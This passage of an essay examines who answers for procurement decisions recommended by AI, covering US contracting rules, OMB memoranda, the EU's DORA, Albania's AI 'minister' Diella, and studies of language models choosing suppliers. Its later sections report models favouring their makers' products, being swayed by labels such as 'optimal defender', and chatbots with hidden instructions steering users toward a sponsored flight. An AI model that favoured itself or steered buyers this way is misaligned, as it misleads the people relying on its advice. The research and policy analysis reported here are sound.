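Suppose a contractor supplies software that reads an agency's 300 service contracts and recommends ending 60 of them. A contracting officer approves all 60 in an afternoon, spending an average of four minutes on each. Only an official may terminate a contract, and the officer signed every termination, but it is less clear whether the officer made the decisions.

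The FAR's ban applies to contracts for services and has no separate rule for software. If an agency's own employee writes the tool, as happened at the VA, the ban hardly applies because no contractor is doing the work. The ban more clearly covers a ranking that a contractor produces and delivers, because the ranking is the contractor's work product. An agency that buys a software licence and writes its own instructions falls between these two cases.

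One argument for accepting the signature is that the FAR's list reserves acts such as awarding, approving and terminating, but not the analysis that leads up to them. The list also expressly lets contractors help evaluate proposals. Senior officials have long relied on other people's reading. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over rates at livestock yards, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but it allowed assistants to sift and analyse the evidence. A signature also identifies one person who has to answer for the decision, which many people inside the VA could not do.

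*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) applies a version of this argument to algorithms. It argues that an agency using machine learning does not give away its authority, because people must still specify the algorithm's objective. That seems right for a system that predicts, say, which factories will fail an inspection, but it is less convincing for a language model with loosely worded instructions. The VA tool's rule about "layers" of care, for example, left the model to supply part of the objective.

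The opposing argument is that officials hand over a decision if they approve a recommendation without examining it. Policy Letter 11-01 supports this view. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* explains that the letter added two tests to the statutory definition. The first covers acts of sovereign power, such as arresting someone, however little discretion they involve. The second covers discretion that commits the government to one course of action when others are available, unless existing policy limits the choice and officials exercise meaningful oversight. The letter also bars contractors from being so heavily involved, or producing work so close to the final product, that they would "effectively preempt" the official's decision.

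The FAR similarly requires someone to certify in writing, before an agency seeks bids for a service, that none of the work is inherently governmental. *FAR Overhaul* tells that person to emphasise how far the circumstances restrict the discretion or accountability of officials "using contractor services or work products". Giving an official a list of 60 contracts with one-line explanations and an afternoon's deadline would restrict their discretion considerably.

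Courts have used similar reasoning outside purchasing. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the telecommunications regulator had unlawfully passed decisions to state commissions. The court accepted that an agency may take outside advice if it makes the final decision itself, but said it may not merely "rubber-stamp" what others decided.

The second argument fits the written policy better, but a court would find it hard to enforce. When the *Morgan* case returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices objected that a lower court had let lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision. Courts normally presume that officials did their job properly, and someone challenging a decision needs strong evidence to overcome that presumption. Software may make such evidence easier to find. Without anyone questioning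 the contracting officer, a log could show that the officer opened 12 of the 60 contracts and never overruled the software.

Neither figure would be conclusive alone, since an officer might agree with 60 recommendations because they were good. Other relevant evidence would include whether the officer had the contracts, enough time to read them, and permission to reject the recommendations. The VA's reviews in February 2025 were so rushed that a signature was weak evidence of a decision even before the AI tool existed.

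### Federal rules when AI output is the main basis

OMB's April 2025 memorandum on how agencies use AI, M-25-21, classes a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Such effects include those on civil rights, access to jobs or government services, health, and critical infrastructure. The use is still high-impact when an official signs the decision, if the official relied mainly on the AI's output.

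An agency with a high-impact system has to do the following:

- test it before use, under conditions close to the real ones
- assess its likely effects in writing, including whether the data suit the purpose, and have someone independent review the assessment
- monitor it once it is running
- train the people who use it to interpret its output
- arrange human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
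- give people affected by a decision access to human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- seek feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must explain the waiver in writing and report it to OMB.

The memorandum's categories fit hiring and benefits better than purchasing. A recommendation to cancel a contract for office plants would not be high-impact, but one to cancel the patient-lift maintenance contract that the VA's tool flagged might well have been, because losing that maintenance could injure patients and staff. The same software can therefore be high-impact for one contract but not another, and an agency would have to classify the decisions the software supports to know when it is. OMB issued the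 memorandum about two weeks after the VA's engineer wrote the first version of the tool.

A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI. Contracts for high-impact systems have to let the agency carry out the practices above, which depends on the seller disclosing how the system performed. The memorandum also warns agencies that contractors may use AI without being asked to, and suggests requiring them to disclose it. Otherwise, an official who receives a human consultant's advice on delegating work may not know that a model wrote it. A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers accuracy and ideological neutrality in the language models that agencies buy.

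These duties fall on the agency, and enforcement happens mostly inside the government. A supplier who lost a contract because of a bad recommendation could not easily sue to enforce an OMB memorandum, because such memoranda generally create no rights for outsiders.

### Responsibility that stays with the bank

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (Regulation 2022/2554), has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. It covers the risk that their computer systems fail, including systems that other companies run for them. Under Article 28, a firm that uses outside technology services remains "fully responsible" at all times for meeting its obligations under DORA and other financial law. Unlike the FAR, DORA has no list of work that a firm must do itself.

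In Bovens's terms, this makes the bank the actor and its supervisor the forum before anything goes wrong. The bank has to explain itself to the supervisor, which can question it and impose penalties. The bank's board is ultimately responsible for managing technology risk, and DORA requires countries to let supervisors penalise individual board members for breaches, subject to national law. Neither the bank nor its directors can answer a supervisor by blaming the supplier.

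Making a bank responsible for work it can't control would create another accountability gap, so most of DORA's outsourcing rules are meant to give the bank some control. They are strictest for a "critical or important function", one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law.

Article 28 also requires the firm to keep an up-to-date register of all its contracts for technology services and to give it to the supervisor on request. The templates that the European Commission prescribed in 2024 cover the firm's direct suppliers and, for critical or important functions, the subcontractors that effectively underpin the service. A direct supplier has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and so on down the delegation chain.

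Firms have struggled to produce accurate registers. In a 2024 trial by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, nearly 1,000 firms submitted registers, and only 6.5 per cent of these passed all 116 data checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, but a supervisor can trace a chain of subcontractors only if every link is recorded correctly.

Article 29 requires a bank to consider, before signing a contract, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already depends on it or on closely connected companies. If the supplier may subcontract, the bank must also assess whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors would leave it unable to monitor the work. The law therefore makes the bank think in advance about Williamson's problem of the buyer who has only one real supplier once the contract is running.

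Article 30 requires every contract to describe the service clearly, state where the supplier will provide it and store data, and give the bank the right to get its data back. For critical or important functions, the supplier must also accept precise performance targets, audits and inspections by the bank and its supervisor, and a transition period if the bank leaves.

Delegated Regulation 2025/532, in force since July 2025, adds detail on subcontracting for critical or important functions. Before allowing subcontracting, the bank must check, among other things, that the supplier can identify and monitor its subcontractors, and that the bank and its supervisor will have the same rights of access to a subcontractor as to the supplier. The supplier must give the bank notice of material changes to the subcontracting, and may make them only if the bank approves or does not object within the notice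 period. If the supplier makes them despite an objection, the bank can terminate the contract.

The supervisory authorities' draft contained an article on how banks should monitor the whole chain of subcontractors. The Commission rejected that article in January 2025 on the grounds that it went beyond what DORA authorised. The final version leaves more of the monitoring to the supplier, but the bank is still responsible for the outcome.

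### A bank's AI chooses a cloud provider

A hypothetical medium-sized bank wants to move its card-payment system to the cloud. Its AI adviser compares four providers on price and past reliability and recommends the cheapest. That provider stores data with a second company, which rents space from a data-centre operator. The bank's head of technology likes the recommendation, but before signing, the bank has to check several things the software did not compare.

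| Subject | What the bank must find out | What it must record or obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Whether a failure would seriously harm the bank | An entry in the register marking the function as critical or important |
| The cloud provider | Whether it is suitable, and whether the deal creates a conflict of interest | The results of its checks |
| Dependence | Whether the bank could replace the provider, and what else it already buys from it | An assessment that weighs the alternatives |
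| The storage company and the data centre | Where they are, who monitors them, and what happens if either fails | Their names and ranks in the register, if they underpin the service |
| The contract | Whether the provider accepts the required terms | Written rights to audit, to object to new subcontractors and to leave |

The bank also has to tell its supervisor about the planned contract in good time, because card payments are a critical or important function.

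A year later, the provider tells the bank that it will replace the storage company with one outside the EU, giving the 60 days' notice set in their contract. The bank has to assess the change and can object. But objecting may have little effect, because a global cloud company is unlikely to redesign its storage for one medium-sized customer. In practice, the bank can accept the new company or begin an expensive move to another provider.

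If the data centre then loses power and customers can't pay by card for six hours, the bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning about it. The bank answers for the outage even though it has no contract with the data-centre operator. Its contract with the cloud provider determines what it can recover from that provider. Compensation for harm that follows bad advice is a separate question.

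The provider may also have to answer to a regulator. In November 2025 the EU's supervisory authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. EU overseers can inspect these companies and demand information. If a company refuses, the overseers can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months. A company that sells AI advice on choosing cloud providers would probably not be designated, because a bank can keep operating if the advice stops.

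DORA also applies to the adviser in other ways. If the bank buys it as an online service, the contract belongs in the register. Advice on purchasing will rarely count as a critical or important function, so the lighter contract terms would normally apply. If the bank built the adviser itself, there is no outside contract to register, but the software falls under DORA's general rules on managing the bank's own systems. Both sets of rules mainly concern whether the software is secure and available, so an adviser could comply with them and still recommend the wrong provider.

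DORA addresses the quality of the advice indirectly. The bank has to carry out its own checks on the provider, so it cannot justify its choice by saying that the system recommended it, and a supervisor who asks for the file would see whether anyone had looked further. The duty to identify conflicts of interest could also reveal that the adviser was built by one of the companies it recommends, which is a serious problem. But that duty covers conflicts that the contract with the provider may cause, and a bank that treated the adviser as a neutral tool might not think to check the adviser for one.

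In the register's templates, a bank records whether it could replace a service and whether it has identified alternative suppliers. The templates have no field for who or what recommended the supplier it chose. If 40 banks used the same AI adviser and it recommended the same cloud company to all of them, each bank could still complete its own assessment correctly. Supervisors who combined the registers would see that all 40 banks depended on one provider, but not that the same software had recommended it.

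## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella ("sun") would join the cabinet as minister for public procurement. It would take over decisions on public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts, step by step. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a law firm's note on the announcement, describes Diella's main duty as assessing each bid "independently and objectively". Taking over tender decisions would have made Diella the strongest kind of delegation adviser, one that assigns the work itself, with the Albanian state as delegator and the winning firm as delegate. US law, by contrast, lets only an official award a government contract.

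The government had launched Diella in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal, where it helped people find and obtain official documents. It appears as a woman in traditional dress, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. Bisha sued in 2026, alleging that the government had used both without permission, which the government denies.

Rama was responding to corruption in public procurement. Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030, and Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) notes that the European Commission has repeatedly called this corruption a major obstacle. Several former ministers were in prison or facing trial when he made the announcement.

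### What Diella had done by late 2026

No published evidence shows Diella evaluating a bid or awarding a contract in the 14 months after the announcement, and the government's statements put that work in the future. On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing. Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama* (2026) ran the speech under a headline that everything would go through Diella, but in the text published by the government's Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. Each business would have a virtual file linked to more than 40 public registers, so bidders would not have to collect certificates. Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but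 its developers were still preparing it to help with these tasks. A second assistant, Gjoni, would join it, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

Official timetables for bringing AI into procurement differ. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to do so by autumn of the following year. According to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), published in October 2026, she promised it for that same autumn. The later date fits better, since the government had not yet built the system in November.

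The plan has also changed. The press office now says that technology will support every stage of procurement but people will make the decisions. If so, Diella will give opinions or rank bids, and officials will award the contracts. But an official who receives the specification, the price ceiling and the ranking from one system may have little left to decide.

Rama also said that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31 per cent of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. If his figures are right, Albania made most of that progress before Diella existed.

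### The decrees and the person they name

President Bajram Begaj issued two decrees that mention Diella. Decree 331, of 12 September 2025, appointed Rama as prime minister, and decree 333, of 15 September, appointed the cabinet. Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025) quotes the wording that gives Rama "responsibility for the creation and operation" of the "virtual Ministry of Artificial Intelligence Diella".

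The decrees therefore make the head of the government, Rama, responsible. It is less clear whether he would answer only for building and running the system or also for the choice of a particular firm. Suppose Diella ranks a heating company first for a hospital contract, an official signs, and the boilers fail in January. Rama could say that the system operated normally and the official chose the company. The official could say that the system had compared more bids than any person could. The prime minister would be responsible in general, but nobody would have to explain to the patients why that company was chosen. Thompson's remark that leaders who take responsibility usually suffer little for it seems relevant here too.

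A human minister would have been easier to hold to account. Parliament can question a minister, the prime minister can seek the minister's removal, and prosecutors can bring charges. Albania went through part of this process with another minister while Diella was nominally in the cabinet. The Constitutional Court of Albania's *Periodical Bulletin of Decisions* (2026) describes how the special anti-corruption court suspended Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister and infrastructure minister, during a criminal investigation. Rama asked the Constitutional Court to overturn the suspension, arguing that ministers have the same procedural protections as members of parliament. The court found that immunity exists to protect the work of the office, and that a minister "remains subject to criminal liability" like anyone else. Euronews Albania's *Albania’s Constitutional Court rejects government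 appeal, upholds Balluku’s suspension* reported that the judges split four to four, which under Albanian law meant that the appeal failed. Balluku kept a seat in parliament but temporarily lost both government posts, a serious consequence for a politician even without a finding of guilt.

None of this can happen to Diella. The government can switch it off, but that would not penalise anyone. The actor who answers for its decisions, in Bovens's sense, must therefore be one of the people behind the software. The way the government presented Diella made this harder to see. Periskopi's *Diella talks in the vault* describes a video that Rama showed to parliament in September 2025, in which the avatar said it was hurt that critics had called it unconstitutional. The video was a recording, so nobody could have questioned the avatar. Opposition members banged their desks and shouted, and the speaker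 suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

### Arguments for and against

Rama mainly argued that software has no private interests. He said Diella needs no salary and "has no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania". The government also said that Diella's decisions would be auditable.

Using software to evaluate bids could reduce corruption. An evaluator who favours a relative's firm can invent plausible reasons afterwards, and a losing bidder will struggle to disprove them. With software, an auditor could in principle rerun the same version on the same bids and check whether the ranking changes. Fewer officials handling bids should also mean fewer people worth bribing. Both benefits depend on what the system records and who may read those records. As of August 2026, the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

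Several experts told Arab News that they were unconvinced. Erjon Curraj, a specialist in digital transformation and cybersecurity, warned that a system with incomplete or outdated data could misread documents, wrongly flag a supplier or miss collusion between bidders. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia pointed out that language models reflect the biases of the society that produced their training text. Human evaluators also have biases and make mistakes, so these objections show that Diella needs testing, and a test might find it better than the officials it was meant to replace. Neither side could point to such a test, though researchers have since run experiments on how AI models choose suppliers.

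Ganascia's other objection would hold even if the tests went well. He argued that a politician takes responsibility for a decision, whereas people who believe a machine is perfect will feel unable to go against it. The opposition leader, Sali Berisha, raised the same issue in parliament, asking, "Who will control Diella?" The question is a good one, even though prosecutors suspect Berisha, a former prime minister, of steering public contracts to associates.

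Tirana Times quoted a Facebook user who wrote, "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella." That would be the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, with the software taking the blame for what people did.

Diella's legal status was also doubtful from the start. Akin noted that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, and that observers saw the appointment as symbolic.

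### The challenge at the Constitutional Court

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the passages on Diella in both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in law. The court considered the case from written documents in May 2026 and rejected it by a majority on 8 October. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reprints the court's statement, in which the court examines three powers of review under Article 131 of the constitution and finds that none applies to the case.

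| Part of Article 131 | What the court may review | Why it did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Letter c | General rules issued by public bodies | The passages affected the prime minister individually and laid down no general rule |
| Letter ç | Disputes between branches of the state over their powers | The lawmakers were not a party to such a dispute, and it did not directly harm them |
| Letter e | The eligibility and appointment of people in constitutional offices | Whatever the decrees called Diella, it held no such office |

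The court gave fuller reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it described the "virtual minister" as an AI program that has no legal capacity and cannot act independently, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. The court called it an instrument for processing data in public tenders. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) adds in its headline that the prime minister has the power to create such a platform and that Diella exercises no public functions. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the passages as unconstitutional.

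The opposition lost, and the decrees remain in force. The government won only because the court did not accept that Diella was legally a minister, and so could not check whether Diella was eligible to be one.

The statement of 8 October also contains a principle that may matter more than the result. It says that the use of AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible and accountable for using those powers. The US procurement rules take a similar position by listing the acts that only officials may perform. If the Albanian government ever let Diella award a contract with no official involved, a losing bidder could cite the statement and would probably have a strong case. The statement would be less useful against an official who signed whatever Diella recommended, because on paper the official would still be exercising the power.

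### The investigation of the agency that built Diella

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project's reporting on the case.

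Prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They have also charged the owners of two technology companies. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. In mid-August 2026 the investigation was still open and prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused, so these remain allegations. IntelliNews reports that Diella's development was not among the tenders affected by the alleged scheme.

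The case is therefore useful mainly for what it suggests about how people rig tenders, not as evidence that anyone tampered with Diella. Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. A program that scored every bid fairly would not have prevented that. It would have had a record of the withdrawn appeals but not the reason for them, although a program set up to look for clusters of withdrawals might have raised a useful alarm.

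### Who sets the criteria

Even if software takes no bribes, someone has to give it instructions. In a hypothetical tender for a clinic, firm A offers the lower price and firm B has the better record. The system scores each firm out of 100 separately on price and experience, then combines the two scores.

| | Price | Experience | Total if price counts for 80% | Total if price counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
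| Firm A | 100 | 40 | 88 | 82 |
| Firm B | 85 | 90 | 86 | 86.5 |

Firm A wins under the first rule and firm B under the second. The software does the arithmetic correctly both times, and both rules look reasonable. An official who knew roughly what each firm would offer could pick the winner by choosing the rule, without tampering with the evaluation.

The same official could write a specification that only one supplier meets, or decide which records the system receives. The political scientist Lutfi Dervishi told Arab News that manipulating or filtering the data Diella receives would "legitimize old corruption with new software". Similarly, before any reviewer opened a contract, the people who wrote the Veterans Affairs tool's prompt had settled which ones were likely to be cancelled.

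People can already rig tenders like this without AI, but Diella would change who can do it. Members of many separate evaluation committees would lose influence, while those who write the criteria, maintain the software and control its data would gain it. Rama's plan also moves purchasing for the ministries into one central body, so there would be more to gain from bribing the smaller group of people who control the system.

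It is not clear who all the people behind Diella are. The decrees make Rama responsible for the system, and AKSHI built it. Tirana Times reported that the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, has presented "Diella 2.0" as part of its work on digital government.

A full record could make this kind of manipulation easier to catch, as the government's argument implies, but only if it covered the settings as well as the scores. An auditor would need to see who changed the weight on price, when they changed it, and whether the bids had already arrived. Without those details, a losing bidder could learn exactly how Diella had scored the clinic tender but not know whom to ask why price counted for 80 per cent.

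## Experiments on AI models that choose suppliers

Companies already use software for some of the work that Albania plans to give Diella. Sourcing tools screen out bids that miss a requirement, score and rank the others, and sometimes negotiate with suppliers. At the shipping company Maersk, AI negotiates but a human expert approves the final agreement, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics. At Walmart, AI settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval.

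*AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, an article from the supply-chain association ASCM, describes a chatbot that runs 2,000 negotiations at once, within exact limits on what Walmart will concede on matters such as payment and termination. Nobody could follow that many conversations, so in practice people only choose the limits, and those who set them are the ones who could explain a bad deal. Exact limits work for a payment term because it is a number. It is much harder to define in advance how good a supplier has to be, and most of the research concerns that judgement.

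Researchers compared the AI's choices with human scores, with benchmarks, or with the choices the same model made after they changed something that shouldn't matter. None of them followed a contract through to see whether the chosen supplier did the work well.

### Scoring bids for the State of Ohio

The study closest to real purchasing used bids that Ohio had already received. *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers*, a summary by the trade outlet Supply Chain Now, describes the experiment, which Finnegan McKinley, Anne Dohmen and Vincent Castillo published in the *Journal of Business Logistics* in 2026. They had three language models (OpenAI's o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1) repeatedly score 123 proposals for 31 public IT projects from 2023 and 2024, then compared the results with procurement professionals' scores.

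The models did well at checking minimum requirements, such as whether a supplier held the right certificates and had included the required documents. On these checks, their scores were fairly stable and agreed fairly well with the professionals'. They did worse at judging what made one qualified bidder better than another, such as its experience, its implementation plan or its claims to innovation. The same proposal could get a noticeably different score on the next run, even with the same instructions. Supply Chain Now gives no figure for these differences. *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (2026) also reports that AI evaluators' scores vary materially, even on simple tasks.

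A likely reason for the difference is that a question about a certificate has an answer in the text that almost any careful reading will find, while judging whether an implementation plan is realistic depends on how the reader weighs many details. A language model picks words partly at random from those it calculates to be probable. If the evidence clearly points one way, this randomness makes little difference, but in a close case it can lead to different reasoning and a different score.

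Experienced buyers also disagree more about quality than about certificates, so the lower agreement with the professionals does not necessarily mean the models judged quality poorly. The variation between runs is harder to justify, because the same model gave different answers.

Even modest variation in scores can change which bid wins. Suppose two bids deserve 80 and 78 points out of 100, and each score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the weaker bid will score higher in about 32 per cent of single runs. If the buyer scores each bid five times and compares the averages, the chance that the weaker bid scores higher falls to about 15 per cent.

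Researchers already use this remedy elsewhere. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) had each model score every proposal five times and used the average, because earlier work had found that averaging brings scores closer to human judgement. It also treats the ranking as more useful than the scores, since language models tend to give high marks to everything.

A buyer who runs the software several times should keep each score as well as the average. Supply Chain Now suggests having a person read the proposal when the scores vary widely, and recommends leaving the comparison of qualified bidders to people. The spread would also help a losing bidder who asks for an explanation, because an official who ran the software only once can't say whether a second run would have reversed the result.

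All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a consistent model can still be unfair. It could choose the same company every time because of its name, and averaging more runs would not remove that bias.

### Models that rank their own makers' products

A company that wants to buy an AI system may ask an AI system which one to choose. The adviser may then show self-preference, a tendency to favour itself or its maker's products more than their quality justifies. (Whether models do this when they assign parts of a task to other models is a separate question.)

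Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for recommendations in areas such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning. They compared how each company's models ranked its own and competitors' products with how those products performed on benchmarks. On average, models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmark results justified. All three companies' models did this to some extent, and OpenAI's did it most.

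A gap of 0.2 positions is small. It would result, for example, if a model put its maker's product one place too high in one ranking out of five and placed it correctly in the other four. That could decide a sale if two products were almost level and the buyer considered only the top one, but it would rarely lift a poor product above a good one. The measure depends on the benchmarks, and a product can deserve a higher place than its benchmark results suggest, for example because it is easier to use. A model may also have more up-to-date information about its maker's products.

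Researchers found a stronger effect when they controlled what a model was told about its own identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write the name of one of two AI models after each word. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o matched the good words to GPT and the bad ones to Claude about 90 per cent of the time. Through the API, which businesses use to build a model into their own software, the figure was 51 per cent, close to chance.

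The difference was that the API version didn't reliably identify itself as ChatGPT. When the researchers added a line saying it was ChatGPT, the figure rose to 91 per cent. When they told it that it was Claude, it almost always assigned the good words to Claude.

The researchers then asked the models for advice on decisions closer to purchasing. In one case, an executive was hiring a marketing manager who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. In the others, a software firm was considering a security product that ran on one of the models, and a hospital was considering a medical chatbot. The answers favoured the option linked to the model's assigned identity 65.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would indicate no preference. Most differences in score were under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, so this preference too would mainly matter when the options were close.

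The best evidence against self-preference comes from computer security. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) asked four models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to choose defences for a computer network on a limited budget. The models then graded the plans on a six-point scale, first without names and then with the names switched, so that ChatGPT's plan carried Claude's name, Claude's carried Gemini's, and so on. Each model therefore graded one plan that carried its name but was written by another model.

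If evaluators favoured their own names, that plan's grade should have risen. The average change over 108 comparisons was zero. By evaluator, the averages were +0.33 for ChatGPT, +0.11 for Claude, −0.19 for Grok and −0.26 for Gemini, and the median for each was zero.

Several differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results. The security evaluators received a full description of the network and of every plan, which gave them much more than a name to judge. A model asked to rank AI companies' products for coding has to rely much more on what it learned in training. The security prompts also told each evaluator that it was a cybersecurity expert, and Lehr and colleagues' results suggest that a model may show no self-preference until someone tells it which model it is. The expert role can't be the whole explanation, because the prompts also asked each evaluator to report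 its model name.

The studies also measured bias differently. Dubash and Friedler compared rankings with benchmarks, so any merit that the benchmarks missed would count as bias. Malacaria and Zhang compared grades for the same plan with and without the label, which is a cleaner test of the label's effect. But their average hides some differences, since two evaluators' grades rose and two fell. The average over four models is therefore a poor guide to the particular tool a buyer uses. The company that sells the tool normally writes its standing instructions, so it decides whether the model is told who made it.

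The makers' names had no average effect, but when Malacaria and Zhang labelled a deliberately poor plan the "optimal defender", its average grade rose from 1.76 to 3.44. The relabelled plan still beat the best plan in only 26 per cent of comparisons, but it won 71 per cent in a version that asked for numerical scores and did not mention reducing risk. A bidder can easily describe its own offer as optimal, though it can't normally change the name of the model that reads its bid.

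### Endorsements, popularity and familiar websites

In March 2026, Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of influence in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, using a benchmark with 200 cases each for choosing a research paper, a product and a job applicant. In the hiring cases, the best applicant met all three criteria (education, experience and skills) and the others met two. The researchers added a flattering but irrelevant detail to one of the weaker options and checked whether the model still chose the best one.

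In the research-paper cases, an affiliation with a famous institution cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 95 to 57 per cent and GPT-4o's from 94 to 84. A chief executive's recommendation for a weaker job applicant cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 83.5 to 41.5 per cent. For products, a claim of high recent sales lowered the four main models' accuracy by between 18.5 and 24.5 percentage points. Pressure was less effective, and accuracy rose slightly for all four models when an applicant claimed to have another offer.

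Some of these details have some relevance in real life. A buyer who knows nothing else might sensibly take ten thousand sales as weak evidence that a product works. In the benchmark, however, the models had better evidence and had usually picked the right option before the detail appeared.

The effect depended on how closely matched the job applicants were. When the others met only one criterion instead of two, GPT-4o picked the best applicant about 98 or 99 per cent of the time, with or without the added detail. This is reassuring for choices with a clear winner, but not for typical tenders, where most serious bidders meet the requirements and differ in less obvious ways. An adviser can therefore pass a test with an obvious answer and still be unreliable when bids are close.

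*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) studied 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. It tested whether the website an item came from affected the models' choices. Real search results differ in many ways, so the researchers needed a way to separate the website's effect from the effects of other differences.

The researchers first had another model, which could not see the websites' names, decide which of the user's requirements each result met. They then paired results from different websites that met the same requirements. To remove the effect of position, they showed each list in every rotation, so each result appeared once in every position. They used these comparisons to work out which websites each model favoured or avoided.

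All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, which is also a general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com and half avoided Expedia. The models largely agreed with one another, so a buyer who asks a second model may get the same bias.

The researchers next paired results where one met exactly one requirement fewer than the other, and counted the cases in which the model chose only one of the two. What happened depended on where the results came from:

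| Website of the worse item | Website of the better item | How often the worse item won (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

The middle row is the fair comparison, because models make some mistakes even when the website plays no part. Models chose the worse item 19 per cent of the time in that row, and more than three times as often when the pairing of websites favoured it.

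To test whether a website's name affected the choice, the researchers took pairs of equally suitable items and swapped only the websites shown. In every area, every model chose the same item more often when it appeared under a favoured name, by between 2.5 and 64.7 percentage points. The name therefore affected the choice, but some effect may be justified, because a website's reputation can reflect strengths that the list of requirements would not show, such as handling refunds well.

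Some of the models' explanations are harder to defend. When a user had set a price limit and a product's description gave no price, the stated reason for choosing a favoured retailer was sometimes that it usually had low prices. The models used an assumption about the seller in place of the missing price, much as the Veterans Affairs tool treated a contract it could not read as one for administrative services.

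Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference can arise without anyone intending it. They invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. One shop's name appeared on the better product in 80 per cent of the training examples. When both shops later offered equally suitable products, the models chose that shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time. The training rewarded only good choices, but the models also learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut, so a supplier could lose business this way without anyone having decided against it.

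Newer models do not appear to be free of these problems. Song and colleagues found stronger preferences in the newer models within the Qwen and Llama families. In Tang and colleagues' research-paper test, the famous affiliation misled Gemini 3 Pro more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Which remedies worked

Telling models to be fair has a mixed record. Lehr and colleagues told models to be "neutral and unbiased" in their advice, but the share of answers favouring the assigned identity fell only from 65.6 to 64.9 per cent. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models the same content under different publishers' or sellers' names and found that instructions to disregard the source were largely ineffective.

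Information and structure helped more, at least in some settings. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots whose standing instructions hinted that they should favour a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the chatbots almost never recommended the sponsored flight.

| Remedy | Study | Result |
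|---|---|---|
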